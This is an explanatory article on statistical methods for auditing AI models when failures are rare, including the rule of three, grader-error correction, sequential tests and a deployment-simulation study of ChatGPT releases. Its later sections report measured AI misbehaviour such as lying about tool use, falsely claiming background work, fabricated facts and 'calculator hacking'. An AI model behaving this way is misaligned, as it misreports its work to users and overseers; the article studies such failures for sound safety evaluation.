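# Choosing which inputs to audit when failures are rare and explanations are local

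## Why is it hard to choose inputs for an audit when failures are rare?

In an AI audit, a developer or an outside party runs a planned check of how an AI system behaves by giving it inputs, such as a question or a half-finished conversation, and examining the outputs. Some audits look for ordinary errors. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes alignment auditing as investigating a system for worrying behaviours, goals or tendencies, such as a habit of flattering its users or of gaming the score that its training rewards.

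People send language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, billions of queries a day, but an audit covers only thousands, or at best a million or so. This would matter little if failures were common, because a model that gives a bad answer one time in twenty will almost certainly give one within the first hundred answers. But safety training has made the worst outputs rare, and they still occur when a model is heavily used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.) *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that, with wide enough use, an improbable event will eventually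 happen. A failure can therefore happen every day and still be too rare to appear in the auditor's sample.

### Failures, graders and failure rates

How often a model fails depends on the inputs it receives. The *input distribution*, written D, is the set of possible inputs together with how often each occurs. Software engineers have long used the term "operational profile" for much the same thing, and Zhao (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Two people can use the same model and see very different numbers of failures because they ask it for different things. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten questions came from the easier test, the model would answer 87% correctly. If only one in ten did, the same model would answer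 59% correctly.

The input distribution D can also shift after the audit. Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that are very rare in normal traffic can become much more common once people search for them, as people do when they write "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

A *failure* is an output or action that is unacceptable under a stated rule. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. Wrong billing advice and leaked account details are plainly failures, but it is less clear whether passing the customer on to a human is one. Unless the auditors settle this beforehand, two of them can report different failure rates for the same conversations.

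The *grader* is the person, program or model that applies the rule. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, used OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, and cautions that its grading procedures, though validated, may be imperfect. When failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real failures. If one answer in 100,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure.

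The *failure rate* is then

p = Pr(failure), for an input drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton write p as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is an input drawn from D, M(x) is the model's output, and C is the rule, which gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n inputs, grade the outputs and divide the number of failures by n. If p is far below 1/n, this estimate is nearly always zero, so, as Wu and Hilton note, it cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from a rate ten billion times smaller.

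An auditor can also draw inputs only from an available pool, called the *sampling frame*, which seldom matches D exactly. Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million conversations, far more than most auditors see, but their main pool left out ChatGPT's enterprise customers, its temporary chats and every conversation with a file attached. If a failure occurred only when a user attached a spreadsheet, grading every conversation in that pool would not have found it.

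### Rare inputs and rare answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can get a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. The *per-input failure probability*, written f(x) here, is the chance that one fixed input x leads to a failure when the model answers it repeatedly in this way. The failure rate is the average of these chances over the traffic:

p = Σ D(x) f(x), summed over all inputs x,

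where D(x) is the share of the traffic that consists of input x.

A failure rate p of one in 100,000 can arise in two different ways. One input in 100,000 might fail every time while the others never fail. The auditor then has to find that input, and testing any other input repeatedly is wasted effort. Alternatively, every input might fail once in 100,000 answers. The choice of input then makes no difference, and the auditor's chance of seeing a failure depends only on the number of answers sampled.

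Real models can show both patterns at once, but researchers have tended to study them separately. Wu and Hilton make their models always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so f(x) is always 0 or 1 and failures are rare only because the inputs that cause them are rare. Angell and colleagues sample many answers to the same input, and for some requests they saw a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. An auditor who graded one answer per input would almost certainly have judged those requests safe.

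### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures happen

An auditor may want to find failures so that developers can study them and repair the model, or to estimate how often failures happen to help decide whether the model is fit for release. In software testing, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, call the search for defects "debug testing" and the assessment of existing quality "operational testing". They observe that debug testers tend to ignore random selection of inputs from real use, whereas operational testing depends on it entirely.

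For example, a shop's chatbot might answer 10,000 questions a day, of which one in 100 is about a refund in a foreign currency. If the chatbot gets half of those wrong and everything else right, it fails 50 times a day, or on 0.5% of all questions.

One auditor suspects trouble with currencies and grades 40 questions about them. About 20 of the answers are wrong, which is enough for a developer to start work on. But these failures don't show the overall failure rate, because the auditor would have seen the same result whether currency questions made up a fifth of the traffic, with an overall failure rate of 10%, or one question in 10,000, with a rate of 0.005%.

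A colleague grades 100 questions drawn at random. Such a sample contains no failures three times in five, which leaves the developer with nothing to repair. A sample with no failures still practically rules out a failure rate of 10%, because at that rate 100 random questions would all pass only about three times in 100,000.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes the same dilemma for neural networks in general, where testers have either tests that expose failures but do not represent real use, or representative tests that expose few failures. Counting the distinct faults found does not help either. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. By Zhao's illustrative calculation, repairing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing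 a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

An auditor can sometimes use the same inputs to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, cites research in which tests drawn from real use found more bugs than a directed search did. An auditor can also favour inputs that are likely to fail and then correct the estimate for that bias, provided the auditor knows how strongly the selection favoured them.

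### Grading an answer and explaining it

The discussion so far concerns *behavioural audits*, which judge what the model outputs or does. A *mechanistic audit* examines the model's internal computation to find which signals carried the relevant information and which steps turned them into the output. It often yields a *local explanation*, an account of why the model gave its output on one particular input.

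Explanations appeal to anyone worried about rare failures because they might warn of a failure that nobody has yet observed. A passing grade shows that one answer was acceptable, but an explanation might show that it was acceptable for a reason that will not hold on other inputs. A failure rate alone is also a poor guide to repair because, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) point out in *Measurement Under Selection*, it does not show where the errors concentrate. They also caution that if auditors looking for such patterns test enough candidate explanations, the best-fitting one may fit by luck.

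Explaining a case takes far more work than grading it. A grader needs the input, the output and the rule, and a model can grade thousands of cases, reading each one once. To explain a single answer, a researcher has to record the network's internal activity, form a hypothesis about which parts mattered, alter those parts, and run the network again to see whether the output changes as predicted. The first hypothesis is usually incomplete, so the researcher has to repeat the process. Software can do some of these steps, but somebody still has to judge whether the explanation is right, and each explanation covers only one input. The work also requires access to the network's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

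### Four ways of choosing

Random sampling selects each input about as often as it occurs in the pool, so its estimates are unbiased, but it finds few failures when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. In one of its experiments, plain random sampling with a budget of about a thousand graded answers found no failures in most of the models tested.

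Adversarial selection means choosing inputs that seem likely to make the model fail. Auditors write such inputs by hand, use a program to search for them, or collect them from past failures. For example, OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave.

Importance-weighted selection also favours inputs that are likely to fail, but by a known amount. The auditor draws inputs from a substitute distribution and multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the substitute. An input that is ten times as likely in the substitute as in real use gets a weight of one tenth.

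In coverage-based selection, the auditor divides the possible inputs into kinds and tests some of each. Coverage can also be defined by what happens inside the network. For example, neuron coverage, one of the criteria that *Operation is the hardest teacher* lists, measures how many of the network's units the tests activate.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each method has gaps.

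### An example with numbers

Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000, or about 100 a day. All the failures occur in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total, or 10,000 a day. The model fails in 1% of these. The auditor does not know that the failures are concentrated there, and has the budget to grade 20,000 responses and explain 100.

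Failures this rare are a realistic worry. Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 would show any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, and the lowest rate they could detect was about 3 in 100,000, three times the rate in the example. It is also realistic that the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures nobody thought to test for will inevitably come to light only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

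Twenty thousand responses is one five-hundredth of a single day's traffic. A random sample of that size would include about 20 conversations of the failure-prone kind and, on average, 0.2 failures. An auditor would see no failures in roughly four out of five such samples. If the auditor knew which kind of conversation to look at, grading 300 responses of that kind would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With random selection, the auditor would need to grade about 300,000 responses for the same chance.

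The 1% failure rate could mean that one in 100 conversations of the bad kind fails every time, or that each of them fails in one answer out of 100. The overall failure rate is the same either way (1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000). But if every conversation of the bad kind can fail, an auditor who finds just one could expose the fault by having the model answer it a few hundred times, whereas if only one in 100 can fail, those repeats would most likely all pass.

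Choosing inputs for the 100 explanations is even harder. If the auditor picks them at random from the traffic, there is less than a 10% chance that any will come from the bad kind of conversation, and about a 1-in-1,000 chance that any will be an actual failure. Grading first does not solve the problem, because most of the time all 20,000 graded inputs will pass, leaving no failure to explain. About 20 of those passes will come from the bad kind of conversation, but their grades won't distinguish them from the rest.

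## How many randomly chosen inputs must pass before a failure rate is shown to be low?

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random from the input distribution, grades one answer to each, and finds no failures. If the failure rate is p, each answer passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

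(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a particular complication. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is below about 1 in 100.

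In the example from the first section, a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, and an auditor who can check 20,000 random responses has an 18% chance of seeing a failure. If the auditor sees none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000, fifteen times the true rate. At 10 million conversations a day, that bound allows for 1,500 failures a day, while the model produces 100. The auditor would need about 300,000 responses without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

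A sample of 300,000 supports the same bound whether the model has ten million conversations a day or ten billion, because the formula does not include total traffic. But the draws must be independent and representative of real use, which Williams and colleagues tried to achieve by simulating deployment. Repeated answers to the same input may add nothing, so 100 answers to each of 3,000 inputs may support a bound of only 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

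The "95% confidence" attached to such a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that this model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

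Samples with no failures also make it hard to compare models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2,000 sampled answers per model typically contained no failure, so the researchers could not tell whether fine-tuning a model on secure examples had made its failures rarer. By the rule of three, each such sample shows only that the failure rate is below 1.5 in 1,000.

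### When a few answers fail

If k of the n answers fail, the auditor looks for the highest rate at which k or fewer failures would still have had a 5% chance. This upper limit solves

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing which i answers fail. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the one above. For small p, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The table shows roughly how many responses an auditor must grade to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

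| Limit on the failure rate | No failures seen | One failure seen | Three failures seen | No failures seen, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 78 million | 46 million |

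Suppose the auditor in the example is lucky and finds one failure among the 20,000 responses. The obvious estimate is then 5 in 100,000, five times the true rate. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1.3 in a million to 2.8 in 10,000, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. (Two-sided intervals need some care when there are no failures. They leave 2.5% for each side, so the upper limit is about 3.7/n, and, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* points out, the nominal 95% is really 97.5%.)

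Estimating a failure rate precisely takes far more data than putting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million model runs, which is a day's traffic in the example.

Combining separate bounds also gives a looser bound than the data allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic and that combining several of its results compounds the pessimism. If an auditor divides 20,000 clean responses equally among ten equally common kinds of conversation, the bound for each kind is 1.5 in 1,000. The average of those ten bounds is also 1.5 in 1,000, which is ten times the bound from all 20,000 responses together.

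To be likely to pass one of the tests in the table, a model needs a failure rate well below the one the test is meant to show. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of answering 300,000 inputs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6 million.

### Stopping when the results look good

These calculations assume that the auditor chose n in advance. Suppose instead that the auditor wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 and keeps checking the bound. The model passes if the first 300,000 answers contain no failures. If they contain one, the auditor continues to 474,000 answers and passes the model if there is still only one failure. The next chances to pass are at 630,000 answers with two failures and 775,000 with three.

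Each of these tests would be valid if the auditor had planned only that one. But a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 now has four chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to almost 11%. If the auditor kept testing indefinitely, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

Starting again after each failure has a similar effect. A developer might patch the model each time and run it on 300,000 new inputs. Even if the patches achieve nothing, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts the model is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

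Sequential tests let the auditor check the results early by making each check stricter. One way is to decide beforehand to assign half of the 5% risk to the first check, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the total risk cannot exceed 5% however many checks there are. The auditor would then need 369,000 answers with no failures at the first check, or 638,000 with at most one at the second.

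Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets an auditor decide after each answer whether to stop testing. The auditor picks an acceptable failure rate, say 1 in a million, and an unacceptable one, such as 1 in 100,000, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each pass adds 0.000009, the difference between the two rates. Each failure subtracts 2.3, the natural logarithm of their ratio. The auditor accepts the model at +2.94 and rejects it at −2.94, which limits the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it to about 5% each.

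The test accepts a model after 327,000 answers with no failures, and a single failure adds another 256,000 answers to that requirement. It rejects a model that fails twice within the first 185,000 answers. The test therefore saves the most effort on bad models, because one that fails once in 1,000 answers is usually rejected after a few thousand.

### When the grader makes mistakes

These calculations assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses, the auditor's 20,000 responses will produce about 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.2 real failures. The auditor would then estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high.

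If the grader flags a share f of good answers and catches a share r of real failures, then the share of all answers that it flags is

q = r p + f (1 − p).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the site's rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). They point out that f matters far more than r when violations are rare. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by a tenth, but if violations make up 0.1% of what users see, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate.

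Solving the formula for p gives the standard correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). An auditor estimates f and r by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged share.

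The correction works well when failures are common, but the example shows that it can be unreliable when they are rare. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and flags 0.1% of good answers. It would then flag 0.1000% of responses from a model with no failures and 0.1009% from the model in the example. In 20,000 responses, that is a difference of less than 0.2 flags, while chance alone moves the count by four or five. The corrected failure rate would be negative almost half the time.

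The auditor also cannot know f exactly. Humans would have to label about 10 million good answers just to make the standard error of f as small as the failure rate. A random sample of that size would contain about 100 real failures, which the humans could have counted without the grader.

The formula also fails if the grader is hardly better than chance, because the divisor r − f is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can become much wider in this case. If the grader flags nothing, the result puts no limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language models that judge conversations with transaction agents. It estimates that the judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and reports that it flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

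Graders may also make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. An average detection rate of 90% doesn't help if the grader misses most failures in the one kind of conversation where they occur. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure error rates on content drawn in the same way as the main sample. This keeps the average error rates applicable to the main sample, but when failures are very rare, the content drawn will include too few to show how many the grader misses.

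The most practical remedy is to have people review every flag. Twenty flags are quick to check, and careful reviewers will remove nearly all the false alarms. They will not find the failures that the grader missed, so the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(r n), where r is the fraction of failures the grader catches and n is the number of responses. If the grader catches a fifth of failures, a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 1.5 million responses with no confirmed failure.

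### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. Aviation authorities wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone could not show that software met such targets.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered projecting the improvement seen during debugging. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

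Redundancy did not solve the problem either. If three separately written programs each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to a claim that a language model and the filter checking its outputs will almost never fail on the same input.

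Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Language models partly qualify, because a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. But a bound of one in a billion still needs 3 billion answers without a failure, all correctly graded. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their 1993 paper and observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle" (here called the grader) then become more important.

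In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that after a long run without a failure, an observer who started with no particular opinion about the failure rate should give only even odds that the system will run for as long again without failing. In the example, 20,000 responses without a failure would justify even odds that the next 20,000 will also have none, and the model will produce those in about three minutes.

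The lowest bound that testing can put on a failure rate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. Some later writers took the 1993 paper to have set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading.

When engineers cannot show that a system meets its target failure rate, they may be able to justify a less strict one, as happened at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the station's software protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The plant also had a simpler hardware protection system, and a review concluded that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software. Tests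 representative of real use later supported that figure, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure at 99% confidence.

### How far prior evidence can reduce the testing

An auditor usually has some idea of the failure rate before testing. Earlier versions of the model may have good records, the developer may have added safeguards, and explanations of how the model works might also provide evidence. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results. The auditor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the "prior"), then updates those probabilities based on the results.

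Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when no event has occurred, partly because different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. They recommend being "candid" rather than conservative. But with so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours only if they gave it nearly even odds of doing so before the test.

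*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The auditor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and the method finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Let θ be the auditor's initial confidence that the rate is at or below a target ε, and suppose the auditor wants confidence c that it is below a less demanding limit p. After a clean test, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where bad rates are hardest to detect. From the result that Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove, the number of clean answers needed is then approximately

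n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than the classical calculation requires.

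In the running example, suppose the auditor is 90% confident before testing that the model fails less than once in a million answers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 then takes about 83,000 clean answers instead of 300,000, which is still four times the budget of 20,000. For 20,000 clean answers to be enough, the auditor would have to start with 94% confidence, and the whole test would raise it by one percentage point, to 95%.

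The shorter test also depends on the prior being sound. If the prior is too optimistic and the model's failure rate is just above 1 in 100,000, it has a 44% chance of getting through 83,000 answers without a failure, compared with 5% for 300,000.

The partial belief also prevents the method from supporting a bound below ε, however long the clean run, because the auditor expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the auditor gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to language models.

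Conservative assumptions can still lead to overly optimistic estimates. The worst-case prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, is not the worst case for another, such as confidence in a bound, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that using one in place of the other leads to unjustified optimism. Poor records can also have this effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers logs that record a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, and finds that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

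Evidence also loses value when the system or its surroundings change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the claim there. The company now wants to make the same claim in a second city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city, the car must drive another 19 million miles there. With 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million, more than the first city required. They apply the same calculation to a new version of the car's software. In a similar example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

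## Can auditors sample the inputs a model will meet in use?

A bound from random testing covers only the pool from which the auditor drew the inputs. If that pool leaves out a share e of real use, the overall failure rate is

p = (1 − e) p_in + e p_out,

where p_in is the failure rate inside the pool and p_out the rate outside it. Testing the pool gives no information about p_out.

Consider the model that fails 100 times in 10 million conversations a day. Suppose all 100 failures happen in the 2 million conversations that include an attached file, and the pool leaves those conversations out. An auditor who grades 1.3 million conversations from the pool will find no failures and can put the failure rate below about 2.3 in a million. That bound is correct for the pool, but the rate for all traffic is 10 in a million, more than four times as high. A larger sample from the pool would lower the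 bound and widen the gap.

### How a pool differs from real use

Before a release, the auditor has only conversations that people held with earlier models. Traffic changes even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

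Some users are never sampled. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Besides the enterprise customers and temporary chats mentioned earlier, this left out people who use the models through other companies' software or through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People who refuse to share their data may well ask about different things from those who agree.

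Tests can also lack tools that the model will have in use. A model that can search the web or edit files can misuse those tools, but auditors cannot observe that misuse in a test that doesn't provide them.

People also change what they ask once a model can do more. If a new model can complete a tax return, users will start bringing it tax returns, but old conversations will contain few of them. Finally, a failure may depend on a cue that has not yet occurred, such as a new product, a news event or a date. Replaying more old conversations would not reveal a fault that appears only when a user connects a service that launched after those conversations took place.

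### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues developed a method, Deployment Simulation, that comes close to sampling from future use. It has five steps.

1. The researchers sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with a current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the "prefix") and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
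3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers are not yet tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are their forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results.

The simulation stops after one response, so it does not capture how users would adapt to the new model over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

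The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as extremist propaganda or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or telling the user that work was continuing in the background when it was not.

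The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

An auditor may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's adversarially chosen Challenging Prompts. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not show a change.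 With smaller changes included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the Challenging Prompts.

The Challenging Prompts do not give a failure rate directly, so the researchers converted the scores into rates by fitting a curve to the records of earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about help with non-violent crime, whereas GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of them, so the curve predicted only 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, hardly lower than before. The simulation had predicted 12.0.

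Overall, the simulation predicted rates better than the converted scores did (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved the converted-score method.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across all 60 combinations of category and model. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

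Any forecast that gets the rough order of the categories right will have a high correlation, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others. The published figures for the 20 categories in GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes each rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2.

The simulation did better than the "same as last time" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is to be expected, because a forecast of no change is less accurate where rates change, and an auditor learns which categories those are only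 after the release.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
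| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools shows the method at its best, because the rate tripled and no record of the old model could have revealed that. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it had become three times as common. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have done slightly worse than "same as last time", mainly because of its forecast for fabricated facts.

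### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the old prefixes differ from the new ones, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. If r(A→B) is the failure rate of model A on prefixes from model B's traffic, then

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate].

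Only the prefixes change in the first ratio, and only the setting changes in the second. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the product. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so those differences must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

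Before a release, an auditor can check the setting by replaying the current model's traffic with that same model and comparing the failure rates. This check would miss faults in the setting that affect only the new model. Auditors also cannot measure the shift in prefixes until people have used the new model. The 2.5-fold figure comes from one change between closely related models, and Williams and colleagues caution that it does not show the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

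### How rare a failure can the simulation detect?

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT releases. Their automated audit of the simulated traffic would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the failure was fairly common.

The detection limit for GPT-5.4, about 3 in 100,000, assumes that the audit would always detect a new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. For the chance of missing any of them to stay within 5%, each can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Each must therefore be expected to appear about 20 times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, a rate of 2.86 in 100,000. The audit of real traffic found no new kinds of failure.

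The rule of three gives a bound of 0.43 in 100,000 for the same sample, nearly seven times lower. But that bound holds only if the grader already knows what to look for and catches every instance. An unfamiliar pattern is harder to notice, and ten appearances may not always be enough.

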